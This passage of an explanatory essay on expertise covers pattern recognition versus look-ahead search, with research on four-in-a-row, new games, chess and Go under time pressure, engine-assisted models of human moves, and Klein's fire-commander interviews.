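- two separated pieces on a line of four squares, with the other two squares empty
- three pieces on such a line, with the fourth square empty
- four in a row

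When Black is to move, the score is

V = centre + C · Σ wᵢnᵢ(Black) − Σ wᵢnᵢ(White) + noise

Here *nᵢ* is the number of times a pattern appears for each side and *wᵢ* is its weight. *C* adjusts the weights for the side to move, because a player with three in a row wins at once if it is their turn, but otherwise the opponent can block. The noise is a random error in each evaluation.

The model then looks ahead by best-first search, always extending the line that currently looks best for both sides. Suppose Black has two moves, scored 2.3 and 1.8. The model extends the first and scores White's replies. If the best reply reduces the first move's score to 0.3, the model turns to the second. At each step it also prunes, discarding any move that scores too far below the best one. After each step, the search has a fixed chance of stopping.

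People also miss things, so before each move the model randomly drops some of the patterns on the board. If it drops White's three in a row along the bottom edge, for example, it ignores that threat throughout the search and can fail to block an immediate win.

Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted their model's weights and other settings to each person's moves. In games between 40 people, the model predicted about 41% of the moves held back from the fitting, far more than chance. Removing the search or the random oversights made its predictions less accurate. The squares that the model visited in its search also resembled those that people looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54. Other people who watched clips of games could tell human players from the model only 55.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

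They calculated three measures from the fitted settings. *Planning depth* is the length of the model's best line of play for both sides when its search stops, averaged over a fixed set of 5,482 positions. *Feature drop rate* is the probability of overlooking any given pattern. *Heuristic quality* is the correlation between the quick score and the true result of a position under perfect play, so it measures how well a player weighs the patterns he notices.

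### Where ninety Elo points came from

In the main experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions, no more than two days apart. They improved by 90 Elo points between the first session and the last. By the Elo formula, a player in the fifth session would expect to score about 63% against the same player in the first.

Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and the feature drop rate fell by about five percentage points overall. Heuristic quality didn't improve and even slipped slightly. Van Opheusden and colleagues divided up the gain as follows:

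| Source | Change in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Deeper planning | +36 ± 11 |
| Fewer overlooked features | +46 ± 12 |
| Heuristic quality | −6.6 ± 3.5 |
| Total improvement observed | +90 ± 26 |

The three contributions add up to about 75 points. That leaves about 15 unexplained, which is well within the uncertainty of the total. People also moved slightly faster in later sessions, so they weren't planning further ahead simply by taking longer.

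In the only experiment in the paper that directly changed people's opportunity to plan, thirty people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Planning depth increased with the time allowed, as it should if it measures how much people calculate, but they didn't play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features at the longer limits, which cancelled the benefit of deeper search. It's hard to see why extra time would make people miss more.

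The researchers also analysed games from a mobile app, to see whether the results held for people playing at leisure. They chose 1,000 users at random from those who had played at least 100 games. Again, planning depth rose with experience and oversights became rarer. Heuristic quality also rose this time, from a lower starting point (0.48, against 0.53 in the laboratory). The laboratory players may have had little left to learn about which patterns mattered. If they began with nearly the right weights for those patterns, the laboratory experiment can't show whether learning the weights is important in other games.

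The depth estimates range from about four to six moves, more than players themselves reported and more than earlier studies found. They are high partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, while people tend to stop. When the researchers added a rule for stopping earlier, the estimates fell, but depth still rose with expertise. The increase in depth with expertise is therefore better supported than the specific number of moves.

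### Noticing a pattern

The paper's title attributes greater planning depth to expertise, but more of the improvement came from overlooking fewer features. Van Opheusden and colleagues interpret an overlooked feature as a lapse of attention. One could equally call it a failure of recognition, since the player has three in a row in front of him and doesn't think to block it. On that reading, recognition contributed 46 points and search 36, although the margins of error are too wide to say which contributed more.

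In most of the positions where people seemed to have missed a four-in-a-row, eye-tracking showed that they never looked at the relevant square. This doesn't establish that they were inattentive, because learned patterns may also guide the eyes. Chess masters, for example, look at the important squares more often than novices do, even within the first five seconds.

A memory test gives some support to the recognition explanation. Much as in de Groot's recall task, 19 people who had completed the training and 19 who had never played saw each of 96 positions for ten seconds and then tried to rebuild it. The trained players left out fewer pieces and got fewer colours wrong. In one example, 16 of them correctly rebuilt a three in a row, compared with eight of the people who had never played. Trained players took longer overall, so some of their advantage may have come from being more careful,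 but they rebuilt the patterns that mattered in the game more accurately in the same time.

Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that practice sharpens players' perception of these patterns, which lets them evaluate more positions per second and therefore plan further ahead. They describe their results as consistent with better pattern recognition. If they're right, some of the 36 points for planning also came from recognition, so the table doesn't separate the two.

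The model could also misclassify recognition as planning. Its patterns are fixed in advance, so it can't represent a player who learns a new one. Suppose someone discovers that a certain arrangement of four pieces wins by force in three more moves, and afterwards plays for it on sight. The model can explain that choice mainly by a deeper search, so the player's measured planning depth may rise even though he is calculating less. The researchers considered this problem and found that they could distinguish depth from the weights of the existing patterns, and that the link between depth and strength held in 22 versions of the model. But they accept that they can't rule out patterns they didn't include.

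That matters more for chess than for four-in-a-row, which has few patterns, and anyone who knows the rules can guess most of them. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect that experts in chess and Go also rely on features that take long experience or teaching to learn.

The paper uses the word "expert" for people who had played the game for about three and a half hours over five sessions, while a chess master has spent thousands of hours on chess. The experiment shows how beginners improve in their first few days, when chunking theory wouldn't expect them to have stored many patterns, but not what would happen after ten years.

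Gobet and Waters responded to the paper in a commentary, *Searching for answers* (2023). They said the paper contributes to an important debate and accepted that players searched more deeply as they improved, but described the game as relatively simple. Gobet co-developed template theory, so his acceptance shifts the disagreement from whether skill brings deeper search to how much of a master's strength the extra depth explains, and whether recognition makes that depth possible.

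### Games nobody has played before

Practised players can rely on patterns, but people can also play a game sensibly the first time they see it. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. The games were variations on tic-tac-toe with different board sizes and rules. In some, the player who completed a line lost.

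Researchers compared people's moves with those of a model that looks only one step ahead. The model scores each move by how much it would advance the player's own line and obstruct the opponent's. It then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. The scoring requires the game's rules but no experience of playing it. A second model, based on the one for four-in-a-row, looks about five steps ahead and uses a more elaborate scoring rule.

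In the playing experiment, 302 people each played several different games against one another. Over 9,892 moves, the shallow model typically gave the move a person made about 1.7 times the probability that the deep model did, and about twice the probability it would have under random play. The shallow model matched people's moves best in 37 of 41 games. The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which few adults are new to, and some of the games in which completing a line loses. Towards the end of a game, when fewer moves remained, deeper versions of the model did about as well.

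People could also judge a game without playing it. Collins and colleagues gave 238 people the rules and a picture of the empty board, and asked how likely a draw was and how likely the first player was to win. To imitate these judgements, the researchers had the shallow model play about six games against itself and averaged the results. Its predictions accounted for 81% of the variation between games in people's average judgements, almost as much as the noise in the data allowed. The deep model accounted for 65%.

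The two papers evidently don't measure depth on the same scale, so their results can't be combined to show that people start by looking one step ahead and reach five or six after a few sessions. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated a depth of about five even for the first session. The shallow and deep models also score positions differently, so the comparison of moves doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

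The result is still informative about where skill begins. Someone who has just read the rules has no stored patterns from that game and doesn't seem to compensate with deep calculation. Instead, they quickly work out what would count as progress and what would hinder the opponent. This ability looks like general cognition, and a chess program lacks it when someone changes the rules.

It is uncertain how general this ability is. Collins and colleagues point out that all their games belonged to a familiar family, so a participant who had played tic-tac-toe or Connect 4 already knew that lines matter and that threats need blocking. The researchers also wrote the scoring rule themselves, so their model can explain how people use such a rule, but not how they arrive at one from a page of instructions. They leave open whether the same approach would work for a first game of chess or Go.

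## Chess and Go played with little time to think

Psychologists have also tried to separate recognition from search by giving players less time. Masters recognise a familiar position in a second or so, but calculating takes longer the further ahead they look. If their strength comes mostly from recognition, they should keep most of it with only a few seconds per move, whereas they should play much worse if it comes mostly from search.

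The weak point of this argument is the assumption that nobody can calculate much in a few seconds. In blitz chess, each player typically has five minutes for the whole game, or 7.5 seconds per move over 40 moves, but players don't have to divide the time evenly. Someone who makes 30 moves in two seconds each has 24 seconds for each of the other ten. Chang and Lane (2016), in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess*, found that people do roughly this, spending considerable time on key moves and making the others very quickly. They also found that stronger players calculated more, and better, than weaker ones.

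Fast games therefore reduce calculation but don't remove it. They can still show how much the extra time helps, as long as there is a good way to measure how much worse people play without it.

### Kasparov against whole teams

In 1988, Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall used grandmasters' ratings of moves to compare normal and speed games, and the quality of play seemed to fall only a little at speed. But Gobet reports in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later objected that the ratings were subjective and had failed to distinguish masters from Class B players even in normal games. Those two groups are at least 400 points apart on the American scale, so a master should score about 91% against a Class B player. Ratings that miss a difference that large could easily miss a drop in quality caused by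 playing fast.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, used results rather than opinions, taken from a series of matches Kasparov had played against national teams. He faced between four and eight opponents at once, with his clock running on every board. At the three minutes per move usual in serious games, six opponents would leave him about 30 seconds for each move.

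Gobet and Simon found that he played only slightly below his normal strength, and concluded that recognition plays a much larger part in top-level chess than looking ahead. After they added four more matches, his median performance was 2682 Elo, and the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points. Some spread is inevitable in such short matches, because an extra half-point in six games raises the performance rating by nearly 60 points when scores are near even.

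In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) put the drop in Kasparov's rating at 100 points and remarked that he might not have called that slight. It would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth. By the Elo formula, a player 100 points weaker than Kasparov at his best would expect to score 36% against him.

Kasparov had other handicaps in these exhibitions besides the shortage of time. In 1985, at the start of his run of them, he lost 3½–4½ to a Hamburg club team of eight. ChessBase recounts that he was tired, knew nothing about most of his opponents and got into time trouble. Tiredness and divided attention would hurt any player, however he chose his moves, so the 100 points may overstate what Kasparov lost by having less time to think.

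However, 30 seconds is long enough for a grandmaster to calculate several lines. Chang and Lane (2018), in *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master*, also think players in these exhibitions probably save their time for the moves that need it. The matches show that a great player can play extremely well with far less than three minutes per move, but not how well he would play on recognition alone.

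### Blitz results and ratings

If fast processes such as recognition account for much of the difference between chess players, the people who play best at normal speed should also play best at blitz. Bruce Burns tested this in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), using three samples of blitz tournaments in which players had less than 5% of the normal time. Their blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in their ratings, a correlation of 0.9.

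This doesn't mean that 81% of a master's strength is recognition. If three players rated 2000, 2200 and 2400 all played 300 points worse at blitz, the differences between them would stay the same, so the correlation would be perfect even though each played much worse. The correlation also doesn't show why the best player wins. Someone who calculates unusually well in three minutes probably also does so in ten seconds.

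Burns also predicted that less time for search would narrow the gaps in performance between players, but less so among strong players if they rely more on recognition. His tournaments supported that too. Van Harreveld and his colleagues tested the same idea on games from an online chess server and on world championship matches. In both, differences in skill predicted the result less well as the time limits got shorter. Unlike Burns, they inferred that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

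Blitz results track ratings closely, though less closely than the results of slow games do. A player with a 200-point rating advantage should score 76% at normal speed. If he scored 64% at blitz, his advantage would have shrunk to the equivalent of 100 points, but he would still be the clear favourite.

The disagreement about strong players is real, and results alone may not settle it. A favourite's score can fall because he no longer has time to search more deeply than his opponent, or because both players make more careless mistakes and luck decides more games. World championship matches offer limited evidence of the effect at the very top, because few people play in them and their ratings are usually close.

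### Counting blunders

Chabris and Hearst measured the mistakes leading grandmasters made in six years of the Monaco tournament. The players averaged less than 30 seconds per move in rapid games and played at about the same speed in blindfold games, where they couldn't see the position. Chabris and Hearst compared these with classical games between the same players, at about three minutes per move. They used a chess program to check every move, and generally counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's first choice.

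| Type of game | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|
| Classical | 5.02 |
| Rapid | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | 7.63 |

In games of 40 moves, a grandmaster would blunder about once in five classical games and a little more than once in four rapid ones. This difference was statistically significant, and the pattern was the same when Chabris and Hearst counted only larger mistakes. The difference between rapid and blindfold games wasn't reliable. Grandmasters can evidently play quite well from memory, although Gobet points out that they may have played more cautiously when they couldn't see the board.

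Chabris and Hearst took the extra blunders as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. Gobet used the same figures to argue the reverse. The players had less than a sixth of the usual time but made only 36.5% more blunders. He argued that if their skill depended mainly on search, examining a sixth as many positions should have hurt their play more.

That last step is doubtful, because each extra move of look-ahead takes more time than the one before. If a player considers three possibilities at every turn, examining a sixth as many positions shortens the search by only about 1.6 plies, since 3^1.6 is roughly 6. Even a player who relied entirely on search might therefore get only a little worse. The rise in blunders shows that grandmasters play better with more time, but the size of the rise isn't evidence for either theory over the other.

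Gobet also noted that a program set to catch blunders misses small inaccuracies, which may lose more games than blunders do at the top level. The blunder count could therefore understate how much worse the players played when they moved faster.

Time may matter even less in ordinary games, at least until it has almost run out. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes an analysis in which time pressure had basically no effect on error rates unless players had less than ten seconds for a move. The proportion of available moves that were blunders mattered far more. One additional bad move among five had about as much effect on the error rate as a 600-point difference in rating.

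### Playing chess while adding numbers

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus went further than most psychologists in playing down calculation. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) summarises their model of skill, in which a novice begins with simple features that an instructor has picked out and an expert acts intuitively. Stuart Dreyfus argued in 1982 that strong masters still perform "at expert level" with ten seconds per move, so their calculations can't be crucial (quoted in Dreyfus and Rousse, 2018). It isn't clear how much he was claiming, because American players use "expert" as the name of the class just below master. If he meant that, he was conceding a noticeable drop.

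He also warned against generalising from chess to other skills. He argued that chess players can look ahead because a future position is as complete and meaningful to them as the present one. Experts in other fields may have nothing comparable to examine.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the Dreyfus brothers described a more direct test, in which they tried to keep a player's mind busy with arithmetic. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played at five seconds per move while adding up numbers that he heard about once a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The brothers concluded that he could play well while the analytical part of his mind was fully occupied.

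This demonstration is suggestive, but it involved one player, and "held his own" isn't a measurement. The five-second limit also restricted his opponent, so any loss of calculation would have hurt Kaplan less than in a slower game. We also don't know that addition blocks the kind of calculation chess requires. Adding numbers mainly takes up the memory that people use for words and numbers, and a player might still be able to picture a short exchange of pieces. A better test would compare the moves that many players choose in the same positions with and without the additions.

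### When it pays to think

Another approach is to compare the first move a player considers with the move he finally chooses, as Moxley and colleagues did in 2012. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) lists this work among several studies in which both experts and novices tended to find better moves when they had more time. Deliberation evidently helps experts improve on their first idea as well as confirm it.

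More thought can't be equally useful in every position, though. Russek and colleagues investigated whether players think longer when it is more likely to help. They used about 12.5 million games from the website Lichess, with 519 million moves, and had Stockfish analyse each position twice, first looking only one step ahead and then 15. They defined the benefit of computation as

benefit = U(best move) − U(first choice)

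Here the first choice is the move Stockfish ranks highest after the one-step search, and *U* is the deep search's estimate of the chance of winning after a move. If the first choice leaves a player with a 35% chance of winning and the best move with 75%, the benefit is 0.4. If the deep search also ranks the first choice highest, the benefit is zero.

In one example, the one-step search's top move is to take a pawn with the queen. This moves the queen away from Black's king and allows White to sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. The deep search's top move is instead to offer an exchange of queens, which prevents the attack, so a player who stops to think here may save the game.

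People thought longer when the benefit was larger. As it rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time increased by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and by 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The relationship was stronger among higher-rated players, although Russek and colleagues call that difference modest. Stockfish's first choices might resemble those of strong players, so they also checked the difference using a model of weaker human players in place of the one-step search.

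Nobody can know how much thinking will help before doing it. A second measure, which allowed for uncertainty about how good each move was, predicted thinking times better. People took longer over positions in which several moves might have been best, even when the first choice turned out to be right.

At the 2026 Candidates Tournament, Hikaru Nakamura spent just under 68 minutes on one move against Javokhir Sindarov, as *Science of Chess* recounts. A player who does that must play many other moves quickly. Russek and colleagues used chess games to calculate how a player's chance of winning falls as their clock runs down. It falls faster and faster, so it makes sense to think longer when the benefit is large, but not in direct proportion to the benefit. On average, players followed this pattern, but they responded less to the time left on the clock than would have been ideal by this calculation.

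This helps to reconcile the results on fast chess. Suppose that in a 40-move game a grandmaster recognises a good enough move 35 times, and in the other five positions his first idea may be wrong. With less time, he can still calculate in some of those five, so his play gets only a little worse. He remains much better than a weaker player, who recognises fewer good moves and calculates less well. But he will miss something slightly more often, and one mistake can decide a game against an opponent of similar strength.

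On this account, Gobet and Simon are right that recognition supplies most of a strong player's moves, and Chabris and Hearst are right that taking away time for search makes a real difference. Neither finding measures how much of a player's skill comes from recognition. Recognition may also help players decide where to search, because they have to notice that a position deserves more thought.

### Adding an engine to a model of human players

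Shorter time limits affect everything a player does, so they can't isolate the effect of calculation. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) instead starts with a network that predicts human moves without search, and measures how much the predictions improve when an engine's calculations become available.

The network is Maia-3, which other researchers trained on human blitz games. Unlike most policy networks, it is trained to predict the move a person would play rather than to find the best move. Its input is the current position, the last eight positions and both players' ratings. Carlson used Maia-3 without further training as a stand-in for recognition.

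His program, Matilda, works in three steps:

1. Maia-3 gives every legal move a probability, and Matilda takes the 16 most likely.
2. Stockfish searches those 16 moves and scores each one.
3. A small additional network uses the probabilities and the scores to adjust the prediction.

For example, Maia-3 might give a natural-looking capture a probability of 50% and a quiet retreat 20%. If Stockfish calculates that the capture loses a knight, the additional network might swap those probabilities for a very strong player. Before training, the additional network makes no adjustments, so Matilda starts with the same predictions as Maia-3.

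Carlson scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood. If a program gave probability *p* to the move a person played, its score for that move was −ln *p*, so lower scores are better. For players rated above 3000, the average score fell from 1.165 with Maia-3 to 0.910 with Matilda, a reduction of 21.9%. This means the typical probability given to the move played rose from about 31% to 40%. Matilda's first choice matched the player's move 68.2% of the time, compared with 61.1% for Maia-3.

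Not all of that improvement came from the engine. To isolate its contribution, Carlson trained two smaller versions of Matilda on identical data, one with Stockfish's scores and one without them:

| Lichess rating | Full Matilda compared with Maia-3 | Smaller version with engine scores compared with one without |
|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 0.5% | – |
| 2600–2700 | 0.6% | – |
| 2700–2800 | 0.6% | – |
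| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Above 3000 | 21.9% | 9.6% |

The version without engine scores predicted moves only about 0.5% better than Maia-3, so neither the additional network nor the extra games between strong players helped much by themselves. Because the full program had much more training, the difference between 9.6% and 21.9% should not be credited to something other than the engine. Some of the 21.9% also reflects Maia-3's lack of training on slower games. On blitz games alone, the full program's gain above 3000 was 18.5%.

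The jump at 2800 in the table is at least partly due to which positions had engine scores, so the small gains in the first three rows don't show that players below 2800 hardly calculate. Carlson obtained engine scores for all positions from players above 2800, but below that level only for rapid games, which were a small minority. In rapid games between 2700 and 2800, Matilda's gain was 6.8%, compared with 0.4% in blitz, though Maia-3's weakness at rapid chess may account for part of that difference.

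The increase from 2.3% to 9.6% in the last column is better evidence, since every position there had engine scores. Carlson repeated the test with Lc0, an engine that searches in the style of AlphaZero, and the gains were 2.5%, 5.1% and 6.6%. The pattern therefore isn't peculiar to Stockfish.

### Did the players calculate?

Carlson looked at positions in which Maia-3's first choice was a tactical mistake, at least a pawn worse than the engine's best move. When the player chose the engine's best move instead, the engine scores improved the prediction by 41%. Carlson takes this as evidence that the player was calculating, because the player had avoided an error that a recognition network would make.

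The figure comes from only 886 positions, fewer than 2% of those in the comparison, and these were selected partly because the player chose the engine's best move. Engine scores naturally help to predict the move in such cases. In another 1,673 positions, Maia-3's top-ranked move was also a mistake but the player didn't choose the engine's best move, and the engine scores made the predictions 3.8% worse.

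How often players avoided Maia-3's mistakes doesn't depend on that selection. Players above 2800 avoided them 69% of the time and players above 3000 avoided them 83%, against a baseline of 35%. Elite players clearly have something that Maia-3 lacks, but it could be better recognition. Maia-3's training treated everyone above 2600 as a single group, with no more data than it had for a single 100-point band lower down, so it had little chance to learn how a 3100 player's moves differ from a 2700 player's. If elite players recognise patterns that Maia-3 doesn't, an engine will improve predictions of their moves simply by identifying good moves, even if the players found them at a glance.

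One result in Carlson's appendix fits that explanation fairly well. Matilda's gain over Maia-3 was 4.1% when players had less than ten seconds left, and 2.6% when they had more than a minute. If the engine were substituting for the players' own calculation, it should help less when they had little time to calculate. The comparison is confounded because players run short of time late in the game, where Matilda's gains are larger anyway. Still, the result counts somewhat against the claim that the gain measures human search.

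Cheating could produce the same pattern, because someone who secretly uses an engine plays engine moves. Carlson removed known cheats and accounts that Lichess labels as bots, which together made up 76% to 98% of the raw data above 3000. Any undetected cheats would make elite humans appear to rely on calculation more than they do. Only 105 players above 3000 remained in the main test, but the predictions improved for 91% of them, so a few unusual accounts can't explain the whole gain. The paper is a single-author preprint, and each reported model comes from one training run, so independent replication would be valuable.

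### The same test in Go

Carlson repeated the experiment in Go, using a network that imitates human Go players and a search by the engine KataGo. For amateurs, adding the search changed the quality of the predictions by −0.12% at 5 and 6 dan and by +0.04% at 7 dan and above, where a higher dan means a stronger player. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. For professionals, the search improved the predictions by 1.82% in games from 2014 and 2015 and 2.22% in games from 2025.

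One group of professionals played before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and the other played in 2025. Professionals have studied with engines since AlphaGo's victory, so they could have memorised moves that an engine favours. If memorisation explained the result, the gain should be much larger in 2025 than before AlphaGo. The margins of error overlap, so there is no sign that it is. Secret use of an engine is also an unlikely explanation, because no program played at a top professional's level at the time of the older games.

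The contrast between amateurs and professionals is less certain. Carlson had the engine search each of 16 candidate moves separately in the professional games. In the amateur games, he ran one smaller search across 24 candidates, which left nearly two-thirds of them without any engine statistics. Amateurs might also calculate carefully in only a few sharp positions, which an average over all their moves could hide.

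The imitation network in Go is a better stand-in for expert recognition than Maia-3 because its training covered professional play from different periods. The engine contributed about 2% when that network was the starting point, compared with 9.6% for the highest-rated chess players. A smaller gain in Go would be expected if some of the chess gain came from patterns that Maia-3 had never learned. But the professional Go models had only about 40,000 training positions each, while the chess models had millions, so the smaller gain could also mean that the Go models had too few examples to learn how to use the engine's scores.

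## Fire commanders and the conditions for reliable intuition

Unlike a chess player, who can see the whole position and plays by fixed rules, a commander at a burning building can't see most of the fire, which keeps growing while he decides. In 1985, under a contract with the US Army, the psychologist Gary Klein began studying how fire commanders make these decisions. The Army wanted to build decision aids for its own staff.

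Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, report that most of the time, fire commanders said they had thought of only one option. Klein's team had expected them to compare two, assuming they had no time for the textbook method of listing the options, scoring each one on everything that matters and choosing the highest total.

### What the commanders reported

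The team interviewed 26 officers, all with at least 12 years of firefighting experience and with an average of 23. Each officer gave a full, uninterrupted account of an incident that had tested him as a commander. The interviewers then went back over it to build a timeline, asking what he had seen, known and considered at each stage. The interviews covered 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, with 156 decision points, defined as moments when the commander could have done something else.

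The researchers sorted the decision points by how the commander had arrived at his action. They counted a week-long fire at an oil pumping station separately because the local crews had never faced anything like it.

| How the commander decided | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 10 | 114 |
| Was reminded of one particular past case | 0 | 3 |
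| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Worked out a new option | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 134 |

Commanders relied on recognition at 127 of the 156 decision points (81%). They compared options at 18 (just under 12%), usually on only one or two criteria, such as speed or safety. About 78% of all the decisions took less than a minute.

At the pumping station, commanders compared options or invented new ones at 12 of 22 decision points, against 17 of 134 elsewhere. They faced a wall of burning oil more than 50 feet high, with no water on the site and very little foam. One commander recalled that "our heads were like stone." The crews spent the third day only planning, and finally called in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do. The commanders deliberated when they could not recognise what to do, though this fire also gave them more time to deliberate, and they were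 deciding as a group.

### Recognition-primed decisions

Klein and colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. When experts recognise a situation as typical, they also know which cues to watch, what to expect next, what they can hope to achieve and how people usually respond. They consider the usual response first, and turn to another only if they see something wrong with it.

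Klein later distinguished three variants of the model, and the 1988 incidents provide an example of each:

- *Recognise and act.* A commander walking round a burning factory saw fire coming through a wall and immediately ordered his crew to turn their hoses on it.
- *Work out what is happening, then act.* At a plastics factory, a commander aimed water at the source of the smoke, which should have turned whitish within a minute. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was deeper inside. His crew then reported that part of the roof felt spongy. He went up to feel it for himself, decided that the fire was probably burning right underneath, and ordered everyone off.
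- *Imagine the action before taking it.* A driver lay unconscious in a crashed car whose roof supports had snapped. The standard method was to cut the car open with hydraulic tools, but the commander thought of pushing the roof aside and lifting the driver out. He pictured the whole rescue at least twice, found no problem, and ordered it.

A single fire can involve more than one variant. A commander once answered a call about a suspected fire in the basement of an apartment building. He saw no smoke at the front, which fitted his guess that somebody's rubbish was burning. In the basement, he found flames climbing the laundry chute and already past the ceiling. He recognised this as the kind of fire that a building channels upwards. Crews attack such fires from above, so he sent a hose to the second floor. He didn't consider evacuating the building because he thought the fire could be contained.

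But the fire had already passed the third floor, and when he checked outside again, smoke was coming from the eaves at the front. He pictured how the smoke must have risen up the chute to the fourth floor, hit the ceiling and spread along the hall. He could no longer contain the fire without great risk to the residents. His goal changed from putting out the fire to getting people out, and he called a second alarm to bring more crews to search the fourth floor and keep the front stairs clear, which had hardly mattered a few minutes earlier.

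### A short search

A commander who imagines an action before ordering it is carrying out a short search. Klein and colleagues compared this to the way de Groot's grandmasters explored a favourite move more and more deeply. The model therefore combines recognition with look-ahead, which usually covers one option at a time and stops at the first that seems workable.

In another incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding on to her. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness. It fastens from the front, and she was face down, so he imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. The next standard device, a strap, had the same drawback. Every other way he thought of to use the strap was too complicated for the crew. Then he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters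 wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It fastens from behind with one buckle. He had considered four options in less than a minute.

The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so the slender woman slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander later realised that he could simply have tied a rope to her wrists. He hadn't thought of it because firefighters no longer considered rope a main rescue tool. Gobet's chess player likewise never considered the winning bishop capture.

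The commander's choice of belt was a failure of look-ahead. He could imagine the rescue, but he left out a detail that mattered. This partly supports Stuart Dreyfus's warning that experts outside chess may have nothing as complete as a future chess position to examine.

### Doubts about the interviews

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people are often wrong about what influenced their own decisions. Klein and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking what the officers had seen, heard and thought at a given moment, rather than simply why they had acted. When interviewers suggested alternatives, the officers firmly denied having considered them, so they weren't just agreeing with the researchers. But an officer who rejected an option in half a second may not remember it a year later.

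The figure of 12% also depends on what counts as a decision. When a commander couldn't name any alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes supplied the alternative themselves. Commanders wouldn't weigh up an option that only a fool would take, so counting these cases as decisions lowers the percentage. If they made up half of the 156 decision points, commanders would have compared options at 18 of the remaining 78, or 23%. However, the researchers deliberately asked about difficult incidents, which should have made comparisons more common than in everyday work.

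The estimates of decision time leave out how long commanders spent sizing up the fire, which Klein and colleagues thought was often the most important part of the decision. A commander who took three minutes to work out where a fire was and a second to decide what to do would count as having decided in less than a minute. The commander might well have spent some of those three minutes reasoning deliberately.

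The study had no inexperienced officers for comparison and didn't score whether the decisions were right, so it can't show that experience led to good decisions. The researchers also didn't formally check whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way. Klein and colleagues acknowledged much of this and offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

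*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) notes that later field studies reported the same pattern in system design, military command and the management of offshore oil installations. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to firefighters. But researchers in this tradition rely heavily on interviews and field observation, so the doubts about people's reports apply to these studies too.

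### Is the first idea a good one?

Klein writes on his website that the model's most critical claim is that experienced people can come up with a plausible option as the first one they consider. Chess is a good place to test this because strong players and engines can rate every move. Klein and three colleagues did so in 1995 and concluded that skilled players think of strong moves first, rather than producing moves at random and weeding out the bad ones.

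In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy and colleagues (2022) repeated the test. They gave 34 players four positions each. For each position, a player had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates and four minutes to calculate before making a final choice. Two grandmasters rated the moves from 1 for a losing blunder to 5 for the best move, with help from Stockfish, a much stronger engine than the one used in the earlier test.

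Among the ten masters, whose ratings averaged 2506, the first move was significantly better than the second and third. The masters did as well after 15 seconds as after the extra four minutes. Players in the two weaker groups, averaging 2227 and 1659, generally improved with more time, and their first moves weren't reliably better than their later ones. Moxley's finding that deliberation helps experts doesn't contradict the masters' results, because his stronger players averaged 2194, close to the middle group's average.

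The result for masters rests on ten people and four positions, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit from extra time. The evidence that extra time helped masters less than it helped the others also fell short of the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.07).

Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) used the same positions and time limits in a larger study, *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, with 92 weaker players recruited through the German chess association. The first moves again weren't significantly better than the later ones. Players kept their first move as their final choice only 37% of the time, and less often in tactical positions (28%) than in strategic ones (47%). Moves scored an average of 2.32 under time pressure and 2.93 without it, which suggests that intuitive choices were worse than deliberate ones, although the paper's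 summary describes them as no worse.

Together, the two studies support Klein's claim for chess players rated around 2500 but not for good club players. This makes the claim hard to apply to firefighting, where commanders have no Elo ratings. A commander with 23 years' experience might be comparable to a chess master or to someone who has played at a club for that long.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

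Daniel Kahneman had the opposite experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. He and Klein spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and found that they agreed on most points.

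Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from Herbert Simon's account of intuition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote in 1992. A nurse who senses that a baby is seriously ill is doing the same sort of thing as a child who sees that an animal is a dog, and neither may be able to say how they know.

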